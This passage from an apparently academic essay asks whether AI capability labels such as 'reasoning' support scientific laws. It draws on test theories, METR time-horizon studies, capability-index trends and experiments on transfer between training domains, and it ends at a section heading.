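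Zhu's predictions show that benchmark scores probably vary along more than one dimension. Researchers could credit a label with some of the variation beyond the first dimension if they named the label's tests in advance, and if those tests predicted one another in new models better than a general average did. "Reasoning" has not yet met this standard, so for now a buyer who knows how capable a model is in general learns little more from hearing that it is good at reasoning.

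## Scales of ability and difficulty, and trends over time

A general factor can rank models, but it does not give the probability that a particular model will answer a particular question correctly. Some statistical theories of testing from psychology do give this probability, and AI researchers have begun to use them. Nathanael Jo and Ashia Wilson argue in *Position* that each of these theories is a theory of capability, because it makes assumptions about what an ability is and how it produces answers. If one of these theories is true of AI models, then there is a theory for a reduction of capability talk to derive.

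### Three theories of testing

Classical test theory treats a score as the sum of two numbers:

observed score = true score + error

Classical test theory treats a test score as a true score plus an error that averages zero and does not depend on the true score. According to Jo and Wilson, nearly all AI benchmarks implicitly assume this theory, since they report average accuracy. If a model would get 70% of all questions of some kind right, its score on 100 of them will usually be between 61% and 79%, and a longer test narrows the range. But the theory has little to do with ability, because the true score is only the average the model would get on more questions of the same kind. It can't be used to predict how the model would do on harder or different questions.

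Item response theory gives each model an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, b. In its simplest form, the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1/(1 + e^(b − θ))

A model with ability 2 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 1, because 1/(1 + e^−1) is about 0.73. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%.

| | Question of difficulty 1 | Question of difficulty 3 |
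|---|---|---|
| Model with ability 2 | 73% | 27% |
| Model with ability 1 | 50% | 12% |

This formula could easily be false, because it requires the ratio between two models' odds of success to be the same on every question. On the easier question, the stronger model's odds are about 2.7 to 1 and the weaker model's are 1 to 1. On the harder question both have worse odds, but the stronger model's are still about 2.7 times as good. The formula fails if the weaker model does better on even one type of question. More flexible versions let some questions separate strong and weak models more sharply than others, or give each model several abilities.

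Skill-mastery theories, which psychologists call cognitive diagnostic models, replace the ability score with a list of skills that a test-taker either has or lacks. In Jo and Wilson's example, calculating 3 + 4 − 1 requires addition and subtraction. A model with both skills succeeds unless it slips, and a model that lacks either succeeds only by guessing. If slips happen 5% of the time and guesses work 10% of the time, a model with both skills has a 95% chance of success, and any other model has a 10% chance. Another version, for questions that people can solve in several ways, requires only one of the listed skills. Other theories link skills, so that mastery of one makes mastery of another more likely.

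### The same answers under different theories

Jo and Wilson gave eight tasks to seven small open models and interpreted the answers using four theories. Average accuracy and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order. One Qwen model was as accurate at spotting sarcasm as at deciding whether any of five words belonged to a category, but item response theory estimated its ability as lower for sarcasm because the sarcasm questions were easier.

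The theories differed more on "social reasoning". A plain skill-mastery theory could explain the models' poor film recommendations only by weak social reasoning. A second theory also included world knowledge, which could account for some of the failures, so it produced markedly higher social reasoning scores from the same answers. A tester would need new evidence to choose between the theories. For example, if the models lacked knowledge of the films, giving them plot summaries should improve their recommendations.

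All these theories treat the remaining errors as random. Jo and Wilson consider this somewhat reasonable for people but wrong for language models, whose answers change systematically with the wording of a question. They found that accuracy averaged over 20 versions of each question differed from accuracy on the original wording by up to 15 percentage points. On a rhyming task, the original wording made one Llama model look worse than its average over all versions and one Qwen model look better. On questions about causes, a smaller Qwen model beat a larger one with the original wording but lost to it with the new ones. The shifts were generally smaller for GPT-4.1 but did not disappear.

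Random errors cancel out as a test gets longer, but errors from wording may not. A benchmark usually has one version of each question, and the same few people write them all. If a model does worse on questions written in their style, adding more of them will make the estimate of its ability more precise but still too low. Jo and Wilson therefore add a term for wording to each theory and assume that it averages zero over all the natural ways of asking a question. Nobody has a list of those ways, but a tester can approximate the average with many rewordings. Any law that links ability to success would then apply to success averaged over wordings, not to success on a single wording.

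### Rating what a question demands

Item response theory usually estimates a question's difficulty from the results of models that have already tried it, so it is hard to apply to new questions. Adding more models can also change the estimates. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Lexin Zhou and colleagues avoid both problems by rating the questions in advance.

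"General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power" gives instructions for rating a question on 18 scales, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. Eleven scales are for cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, and five are for areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long it would take a competent person. For example, a puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of a panel of five people.

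The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models. A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions that are no more demanding on any other scale than on this one. On knowledge of natural science, Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 and got 62% of the relevant questions right. If the test repeated the 699 hardest of these questions 500 times, the model's accuracy would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level would not have changed.

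The law this suggests is that a model is likely to succeed at a question when its abilities exceed the question's demands, and that its chance of success falls along an S-shaped curve as the demands rise. Zhou and colleagues tested how well the demand ratings predict success by using them to train a separate predictor for each model. They scored each predictor by how often it gave a question the model got right a higher chance of success than one the model got wrong, so guessing at random would score 0.5. The average score was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for tasks left out of the training data and 0.75 for entire benchmarks left out. A language model trained to predict success from the text of the questions also scored 0.84 on familiar tasks, but it did worse on unfamiliar ones and took 300 hours to train instead of four seconds.

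This is the strongest candidate proposed so far for a law in capability terms. The ratings do not depend on whether any model succeeded, so the law could be false, and it covers tasks that were not used to fit it. Each model's abilities have to be measured, but that does not rule it out as a law, since Hooke's law also requires measuring each spring's stiffness.

The predictor's success shows that the ratings are informative, but it does not establish the proposed law, because the predictor could combine the ratings in any way that worked instead of simply comparing abilities with demands. The curves for the separate scales support the law more directly. Models generally succeeded less often as demands rose, although the decline was much sharper on some scales than on others.

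It is also unclear how much the labels contribute. The predictor relied partly on how unusual a question was, how long it took and how easy it was to guess, none of which is a capability. Questions that demand a lot on one scale also tend to demand a lot on others. The next step would be to compare the 18 scales with a single rating of overall difficulty. If that rating predicted success equally well, the separate labels would again add nothing.

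The ability profiles give some reason to expect the scales to do better. Scores for knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while models trained to reason step by step did clearly better on logical and quantitative reasoning, even when they were small. A reasoning model with 14 billion parameters got 70% of all questions right, close to the 68% of Llama 3.1 405B, a model nearly thirty times as large. A single overall ability would not explain why size and training have different effects on different scales. This difference gives the label "reasoning" some of the content that correlations among benchmarks failed to give it. Since the reasoning models differed from the others in more than one way, a better test would be to train copies of one model with and without step-by-step reasoning and compare their profiles.

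### Task length as a measure of difficulty

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, uses a simpler scale of demand, the time a task takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes a later version with 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering. METR times professionals on each task and averages the times of those who succeed. For the 29% of tasks without usable times, it uses an expert's estimate.

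AI agents then attempt the tasks repeatedly. METR fits a curve to each agent's results, in which P is the chance of success and t is the human time:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = α − β log₂ t

The constants α and β differ between agents. An agent's *time horizon* is the human working time t at which its probability of success P is 50%. For GPT-4 it is about 4 minutes. The AI's own working time does not affect its time horizon. The model is a form of item response theory that uses human time as the measure of difficulty, so a tester can estimate how hard a new task is before any AI has tried it.

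The scale is uneven, however. Nguyen and Fithian fitted curves that allowed difficulty to rise with human time at different rates, and these predicted results on new tasks better than METR's curves did. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

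The relation also depends on the type of work. Nguyen and Fithian cite studies in which human time predicted AI success poorly, one on understanding videos and another on a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Even for software, METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. According to The Decoder, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to reach that range.

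### Deriving success rates from a constant failure rate

A person who can do one day's work can usually do two days' work by repeating the process. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) asked why AI agents do so much worse on longer tasks and proposed a simple derivation.

Suppose that a task consists of many small steps, and that the number of steps is proportional to the time a person would need. An agent has the same chance of failing at each step, whatever happened before, and one failure ruins the whole task. The chance of finishing is then the chance of success at one step multiplied by itself once for every step. If h is the time horizon,

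P = 0.5^(t/h)

An agent's horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive element. An agent with a one-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task. A two-hour task is like two one-hour tasks in a row, so the chance is 50% × 50%, or 25%. A one-hour task is like four fifteen-minute tasks in a row, so the chance of completing a single fifteen-minute task is about 84%, which gives 50% when multiplied across all four.

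This is a small reduction in Nagel's sense. It derives a law about task length from assumptions about steps, using the bridge law that the number of steps in a task is proportional to the time a human takes to do it. The derived law and the assumptions both describe what an agent can do, so the derivation explains success on long tasks by success on short ones, but doesn't explain either in terms of parameters or circuits.

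Kwa and colleagues found that the length of task at which agents succeed 50% of the time had been doubling every 207 days, and the length at which they succeed 80% of the time every 204 days. On Ord's account, halving the failure rate per minute doubles both lengths, which also explains why they have grown at nearly the same rate.

On this account, the 80% horizon should also be about a third of the 50% horizon, since ln 0.8/ln 0.5 is 0.322. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its predicted 80% horizon was 19 minutes. The measured value was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But Kwa and colleagues report that 80% horizons are generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, rather than about three times.

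### How well the derivation fits

Ord had called his account merely suggestive and asked for formal tests. In February 2026, after a reanalysis of METR's data, he withdrew the constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The reanalysis used a more general formula:

P = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is the original formula. When k is below 1, the failure rate falls as a task goes on, so an agent that gets through the beginning without failing is more likely to finish. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

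Here are the chances of success for an agent with a horizon of one hour. METR's curve is drawn for the case in which the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon:

| Time a person needs | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98.9% | 94.2% | 98.4% |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% | 33% |
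| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 11% |

If either of the other curves is right, the constant rate greatly underestimates success on long tasks. Those two curves are hard to tell apart in the middle of the range but differ for very short tasks. In one case Ord gives, the length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time is twenty times shorter on one curve than on the other.

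Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that an agent's failure rate can appear to fall as a task goes on even when it is constant within each task. Suppose half the tasks of every length are hard and half are easy. An agent's half-life is 30 minutes on the hard ones and four hours on the easy ones, and its failure rate never changes during a task. Its average chance of success is then 55% at one hour and 38% at two hours. If it had the same constant failure rate on all tasks, doubling the length would square the chance of success, giving only 30%. The failure rate appears to fall because most of the successes on longer tasks are on easy ones. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

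Repeated attempts at the same task can help show whether the failure rate is constant. If it is, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as to succeed once at a two-hour task of the same kind. In the example, both chances are 38%. If two successes at one hour are more likely than one at two hours, the agent's failure rate rises during a task, and if they are less likely, it falls.

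Zhao found no model in METR's data whose failure rate clearly fell. For the five leading models in an earlier release of the data, the rate seemed to rise. In the later release, it seemed to rise for most leading models in the main analysis, but for none of the ten when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. These results assume, among other things, that repeated attempts are independent and that tasks of different lengths have a similar mix of difficulty. An apparent rise could also mean that longer tasks are harder per minute. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give agents shorter and longer versions of the same task.

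Ord's formula is therefore a poor description of METR's tasks as a whole, though its assumptions might be roughly right for some individual tasks. The broader regularity, that agents succeed less often at software tasks that take people longer, is much better supported. It is an experimental law of limited scope, and it was useful to Ord as the gas law was to kinetic theory, because it gave him something definite to derive and a way to find out that he was wrong.

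### Trends in capability indices

The laws proposed so far relate a model's ability to a task's difficulty, and none includes time as a variable, but the best-known charts of AI progress plot ability against time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) used item response theory to put models tested on different benchmarks on one scale. The method used no data on dates or computation, yet the estimated abilities rose in a straight line over time. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 (*Frontier Lag*, 2026).

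Epoch AI found that the best score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards models for doing tasks well. Epoch AI also points to a smaller, 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes a similar change inside one company. It estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the rate on Anthropic's own version of the index was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other methods and was 1.4 when METR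 included models from all developers. Outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

People disagree about what caused the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computation was not responsible, and that it tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests instead that Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. The acceleration of 2024 came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's showed none at the time. Anthropic's scores began to rise about twice as fast in late 2025, so each company accelerated once.

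The choice of measure matters as well. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the trend in his company's pretraining loss and proposed that companies use loss, among other measures, to pace their development. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a pioneer of scaling laws, replied with Anthropic's loss curve. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, warned that loss misses what models gain from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives figures from the reply:

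| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 is the best of the four at predicting text but third on the index. Charts of loss and capability could therefore show different rates of progress over the same years, and a law that predicted capability from loss would also have to specify the training that followed pretraining.

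### Why a trend is not a law about models

In Popper's terms, the rise of the index is a trend, because it lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. Those conditions include the number of researchers, the computation available to them and the methods they have discovered. If a company finished a model in 2026 but released it in 2028, the delay would change the chart but not the model's chance of fixing any particular bug. A law about models should give the same chance in both years, as the relation between ability and difficulty does.

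The shape of a trend also depends on the scale. Item response theory estimates ability by assuming a particular S-shaped curve. A different curve could fit the same answers while stretching some parts of the scale and compressing others. This would not change the order of the models, but it could make a constant rate of progress look like an acceleration. Time horizons have the same problem because their scale is uneven.

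There may still be laws behind the trends. If doubling the number of researchers or the supply of computation always raised the index by a predictable amount, that would be a law about research, and economists could test it on companies that grew at different rates. It would not reduce to facts about the inside of a model, because it would depend on budgets, discoveries and what companies choose to build. Anyone who extends the line on the chart assumes that all of these will keep changing as they have, and that assumption has failed once at OpenAI and once at Anthropic since 2024.

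## Whether training in one capability improves others

In transfer experiments, researchers train a model on one kind of task and measure how its scores on other kinds change. This can help to show whether coding and mathematics scores rise together because one ability governs both or because developers pay for training in both. The training is an intervention, so it tests whether performance on the other tasks depends on what was trained.

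If "reasoning" names a single ability, and training a model on mathematics improves it, the model's scores in science, logic and planning should rise too. Even if reasoning is a single ability, though, those scores might not rise, because the training might improve only the model's knowledge of mathematics. The scores might also rise without any improvement in reasoning if the training teaches a habit that helps on any test, such as putting the final answer where the scoring program reads it.

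### The Transferability Index

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 openly released models that had become good at mathematics through further training. They compared each model with the one it was made from on twelve benchmarks: four in mathematics, four in other reasoning (science, coding, medicine and planning), and four in tasks that require little reasoning, such as following instructions or answering questions about a passage.

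The relative gain on a benchmark is the new score minus the old one, divided by the old one. With ΔR for the average relative gain in a group, the Transferability Index is

TI = 100 × ΔR(other group) / ΔR(mathematics)

If a model's mathematics scores rise by 50% on average and its scores in another group rise by 10%, its index for that group is 20. A negative index means that the scores in that group fell while the mathematics scores rose.

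The paper lists indices for 15 models. On other reasoning tasks, 14 of the 15 indices were positive, although nine of those 14 were below 35. On tasks that need little reasoning, the results depended on the training method. All nine models trained by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce worked solutions, had negative indices. Five of the six models trained by reinforcement learning had positive indices, and the exception was DAPO-Qwen-32B, at −6.8.

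These models also differed in size, data and origin, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned from solutions written by a larger model, and another received rewards for correct final answers. Some of the scores were:

| Benchmark | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
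|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Reinforcement learning improved all twelve scores. Supervised fine-tuning raised the science and planning scores but lowered the coding and medicine scores and all four scores on tasks that need little reasoning. It also changed the model's habits more than reinforcement learning did. When asked to write a resignation email, the model trained with supervised fine-tuning used words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", as if it were still solving a mathematics problem.

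The index is less informative than the scores behind it. Because it divides by the old score, it gives most weight to tests the model originally failed. Planning accounts for about 87% of the total relative gain in other reasoning from reinforcement learning. The planning questions were multiple choice, and guessing would normally score well above the untrained model's 10.7%, so that model was probably not answering in the expected form. A third copy, trained on solutions without extended reasoning, had an index of 741.5 mainly because its mathematics had hardly improved. For other reasoning, the paper reports indices of 79.6 for reinforcement learning and 68.6 for supervised fine-tuning with extended reasoning, but its formula and published scores give about 84 and 86. Reinforcement learning's advantage in this experiment is therefore clear in coding and on tasks that need little reasoning,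 but not in the index for other reasoning.

### Teaching mathematics in different ways

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, compared five ways of training on mathematics, each against a similar model without that training:

- Further pretraining on mathematical text gave mixed results. One model improved on six of eight general reasoning tests and another on four.
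- Fine-tuning on questions and answers from science and engineering as well as mathematics improved four of the eight.
- Fine-tuning on short solutions lowered six of the eight, whether the solutions used words or program code.
- Fine-tuning on long solutions that include checking and correction helped much more. With only 817 problems, a model called LIMO improved on all six tests outside mathematics, and its score on a set of logic grid puzzles rose from 26.4% to 44.5%.
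- Reinforcement learning also helped in most cases.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model on about 1,000 mostly mathematical questions with long solutions. Its score on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, rose from 65.4% to 73.9%. When they instead trained the original model on the same questions with solutions shortened by another model, its score fell to 59.6%. Training on the long solutions also made the model write much longer answers in other subjects. The improvement in logical reasoning may therefore have come from a habit of working at length and checking, rather than from anything specific to mathematics.

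Later studies found that supervised fine-tuning can transfer more widely than Huan's experiment suggested. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, reproduced the weak transfer by training a model on long solutions for one pass through the data, compared with one and a half in Huan's experiment. When they extended training to eight passes, scores outside mathematics typically fell and then recovered. By the end, coding had risen from 37.5% to 55.1%, science from 44.1% to 63.3% and instruction following from 64.2% to 68.9%. Weaker models trained on the same solutions gained little or got worse, and seemed to copy the length of the solutions without learning to use them.

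The amount of data mattered as well. In reinforcement learning a model typically makes several attempts at each question, but comparisons usually give supervised fine-tuning only one solution per question. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed this difference in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* by giving supervised fine-tuning as many attempts as reinforcement learning, about 138,000 in all, most with wrong final answers. The two methods then transferred about equally well from mathematics to general reasoning, and supervised fine-tuning did better when a tenth of its solutions came from a different, stronger model.

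### Asymmetric transfer

Experiments that start only from mathematics cannot show whether transfer works equally well in both directions. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, used reinforcement learning to train copies of one small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 questions from one of four subjects. The logic questions were about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth, and the puzzles were of 36 other types. The table gives the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, over the course of training:

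| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training on logic improved mathematics scores almost as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics improved logic scores by only 9 points. This asymmetry alone does not rule out a single ability underlying both, because the same increase in ability can add more points on one test than on another.

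The results for science and puzzle training are harder to explain by a single ability. Neither training included mathematics or logic questions. If both tests depended on only one ability, the training that raised the mathematics score more should also have raised the logic score more, whatever the shape of the curves. Science training raised mathematics slightly more than puzzle training did, but it raised logic by 3.6 points, while puzzle training raised it by 12.8. The difference in mathematics could be due to chance, but then the gains in logic should have been about equal. Puzzles and islander problems probably share something narrower than "reasoning".

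Some of the gains may come from the model giving more answers that the scoring program could read, rather than from greater ability. The science test, GPQA, has four choices per question, so guessing scores 25%. The model began at about 10%, rose to 19.6% after training on mathematics and reached 21.5% after training on logic. Because all these scores are below chance, the increases don't show that the model knows more science or reasons better about it.

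Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained two models on mathematics, a base model and a version already taught to follow instructions. The base model's score on logic grid puzzles rose from 0.3% to 21.5%, while the instruction-following version's fell from 31.5% to 29.7%, so the base model's gain probably came mostly from learning the answer format. But on islander problems the instruction-following version improved from 10.1% to 25.0%, which is harder to explain by format. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) also attributes part of an apparent gain in mathematics to learning the answer format. Its base model had scored only 13% on the test, largely because it did not follow the required template.

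### The order of training

Yang and colleagues also trained models on two subjects in succession. A model trained on mathematics and then science scored 83.3% in mathematics and 40.8% in science. A model trained in the reverse order scored 77.8% and 25.4%. Training on science alone had given 38.3% in science, so adding mathematics before science raised the science score by 2.5 percentage points, while adding it afterwards lowered the score by 12.9.

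If each subject added a fixed amount to each ability, the order of training would not matter. Because it does, a statement such as "training on mathematics improves science" is incomplete without specifying what the model has already learned.

When Yang and colleagues added logic as a third subject, each of the three training sequences with mathematics before science had a higher average score than any of the three with science before mathematics. The same was true when they added puzzles instead of logic. Training on all three subjects at once did better still, and with logic as the third subject it raised the logic score to 95.4%, compared with 88.1% for training on logic alone. All these results come from a single small model. The researchers say they cannot tell whether the cause is the model's pretraining data, knowledge that the subjects share or the way the training method works.

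### When the teacher matters more than the subject

In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model assigns a probability to each token. Training makes the student more likely to choose tokens to which the teacher assigned a higher probability than the student did. Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Every Coin Has Two Sides* to vary the teacher and the questions separately.

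In one study, transfer depended heavily on whether the teacher and student came from the same base model. When they did, training on mathematics questions improved the student's coding about as much as training on coding questions, but otherwise coding questions improved it much more. Students also didn't always learn more from the stronger teacher. Light-R1-14B was better at mathematics than Polaris-7B, but a student from the same base model as Polaris learned more mathematics from Polaris.

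One experiment trained a student model with two teachers, using Light-R1 for mathematics questions and Polaris for questions on science and following instructions. Increasing the share of mathematics questions lowered the student's scores on all four mathematics tests. More mathematics questions meant less training from Polaris, which was very good at mathematics and was passing that ability to the student even when training it on other subjects.

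Transfer could also be harmful. A teacher model called JustRL was worse at science than its student, and training with it lowered the student's science score whether the training questions were about mathematics or science.

These results suggest that a student's score in each subject moves towards the score of a teacher of the same origin, whatever subject the questions cover. This rule predicts the direction of change from the teacher's scores, before any training. Its main condition, a shared origin, is easy to check by looking up where the models came from or measuring how often their most likely next tokens match. But the rule has been shown only for fairly small models, and Li, Kong and colleagues report that in large-scale training, students often fail to match teachers that had learned by supervised fine-tuning.

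Wide transfer of this kind is weak evidence that mathematics and coding depend on one ability. The training moves the student towards the teacher's whole way of answering, so it changes both abilities directly. Stronger evidence would require an intervention on mathematics that changes coding only through its effect on mathematics.

### Whether subjects are the right variables

One reading of these experiments is that subjects such as "mathematics" and "coding" are the wrong variables for a law. Li, Pan and colleagues used two training sets that they classed as mathematics, one of ordinary problems and one of Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The base model scored 70.1% on HumanEval, a coding test. Training on ordinary problems raised the score to 82.0%, while training on Countdown lowered it to 23.8%. But ordinary problems lowered the score on MBPP, another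 coding test, from 64.8% to 39.2%. In this model, the effect of "training on mathematics" on "coding ability" depended on which problems and which test were used.

Steps in solving a problem might be better variables than subjects such as mathematics. Ren and colleagues trained a model on long solutions to Countdown and raised its science score from 44.1% to 53.0%. Training on varied mathematics problems with brief solutions raised it to 48.3%. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes a model that almost never proposed a hypothesis or backtracked when solving olympiad mathematics problems. After fine-tuning on puzzle solutions alone, it began to make such moves in mathematics too. A law about checking or backtracking would still be about capabilities, since these are things models can do. Replacing "mathematics" with a teacher's origin or the contents of the pretraining data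 would move the law further from capabilities.

On the other reading, transfer does follow laws, and researchers are still finding their *ceteris paribus* conditions. For example, researchers found exceptions to the claim that reinforcement learning transfers and supervised fine-tuning does not, and traced them to the number of passes, the number of solutions and the strength of the starting model. Anyone can check these conditions before seeing a test score, so adding them does not make the claim empty. Even the strange effects of Countdown depended on whether the model already followed instructions. In the version that did, Countdown lowered the HumanEval score only from 82.9% to 79.9%.

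Some asymmetries have also recurred. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning on questions from fields such as law and finance improved mathematics and coding, while training on mathematics or coding did not reliably improve performance in those fields. Yang and colleagues similarly found that training on other subjects improves mathematics more than training on mathematics improves them. But the main experiments in both studies used models derived from Qwen, and Yang and colleagues suspect that Qwen saw so much mathematics in pretraining that almost any further training would draw out its mathematical ability. If they are right, the asymmetry depends on how much of each subject a model has already seen, and a model pretrained on plenty of logic and little mathematics should show the opposite pattern.

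The evidence favours the first reading for laws that mention only subjects, because the same pair of subjects can show positive, negative or no transfer. It does not rule out laws that also include other variables. Researchers might have to measure transfer separately for each starting model, but there could still be a law if a few measurements were enough to predict the rest.

### Predicting transfer in advance

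Research on languages shows what such predictions could look like. *ATLAS* (2025) measured how much training on one language helps a model with another. Languages that share a script help each other more on average, but transfer between two languages is often unequal, as with Chinese and Farsi. *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies* (2026) then predicted these measurements from recorded features of the languages. To predict transfer between two languages, the researchers fitted the method without any results involving one of them. The predictions correlated with the measurements at 0.705, which accounts for about half of the variation. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) added terms for transfer between languages to Hoffmann's scaling formula and found similar patterns of transfer in models of different sizes.

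A law of transfer between capabilities would need to predict which other scores will rise or fall, and by roughly how much, given a starting model, a training method, a set of questions and what the model had already learned. Its predictions should hold for tests and models that nobody used in finding the law, and should be more accurate than assuming that every score rises by the average amount. It should also predict the effects of reversing the order of training.

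Asymmetric transfer may be the hardest part to explain. *Transferability for General Reasoning*, a 2026 study of training on several subjects, estimates transfer by comparing gradients, the directions in which each subject's questions push a model's parameters. Suppose g₁ and g₂ are the gradients for mathematics and logic. To a first approximation, a small step of size η along g₁ changes the expected reward on logic questions by η(g₁ · g₂), and a step of the same size along g₂ changes the expected reward on mathematics questions by the same amount. Transfer is symmetric under this approximation, so the asymmetries that Yang and colleagues found must come from something it omits, such as the length of training, how the optimizer adjusts each step, or the difference between rewards and test scores.

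A law about "reasoning" would also have to predict where transfer stops. If training on mathematics improves reasoning, it should help with unfamiliar logic problems more than with recalling facts, after researchers control for answer format and how much each score can rise. If it helps equally with everything, the experiment supports a general ability or habit, and the label "reasoning" again doesn't help explain the result.

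## Reduction and explanation where there are no laws

Most regularities researchers have found in AI models concern scores on particular tests or performance in general, and few depend on a broad label such as "reasoning". On Nagel's model of reduction, there is therefore little about these labels to reduce. But some philosophers think Nagel demanded too much, and scientists often explain things for which they have no law.

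### Fields without full theories

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William Wimsatt, David Hull, Sahotra Sarkar and others objected that Nagel's model of reduction is too narrow for biology and neuroscience. They wanted an account that also covers models of particular systems.

Kenneth Schaffner kept Nagel's idea of derivation but relaxed it. He allowed scientists to derive a corrected version of the old theory if it was strongly analogous to the original. He also allowed partial reductions, in which some of the attempted derivations fail.

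Ronald Endicott's *Reinforcing the Three 'R's* describes Schaffner's example from genetics. Until the late 1950s, geneticists typically defined a gene in three ways: as the smallest piece of a chromosome that could mutate, the smallest piece that could recombine with the matching chromosome, and the piece responsible for a trait. These turned out to be different stretches of DNA. In the 1960s geneticists began to call them mutons, recons and cistrons, and only cistrons played roughly the role of Mendel's genes. Molecular genetics could therefore yield a revised theory of genes, but not Mendel's own.

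Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues defend a general form of Schaffner's model. Scientists add assumptions about a particular kind of case to the reducing theory, use bridge laws to derive a corrected version of the theory being reduced, and check that it closely resembles the original. In *Confirmation and the Generalized Nagel-Schaffner Model of Reduction*, Tešić notes that the model is for theories that apply to largely the same things, and reports the argument that, after a reduction, evidence for the reducing theory supports the reduced theory too. If so, deriving the correlation between coding and mathematics from facts about training data would have a practical benefit, because evidence about the data could support the correlation for models that nobody had tested.

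These versions tolerate errors, exceptions and gaps, so a few rough laws about capabilities would be enough for a reduction. But a reduction still needs some generalization to derive or correct, such as "Models that are good at coding are usually good at mathematics." A list of labels with scores would not be enough.

Lorenzetti (2024) argues in *The Justification Gap Problem for Theory Reduction* that Nagelian models also fail to justify their bridge laws. He proposes identifying a theory's quantities by the roles they play. This does not help with the labels either, because, as in Lewis's method, a label has a definite role only if laws connect it to other things.

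### Explaining the same observations

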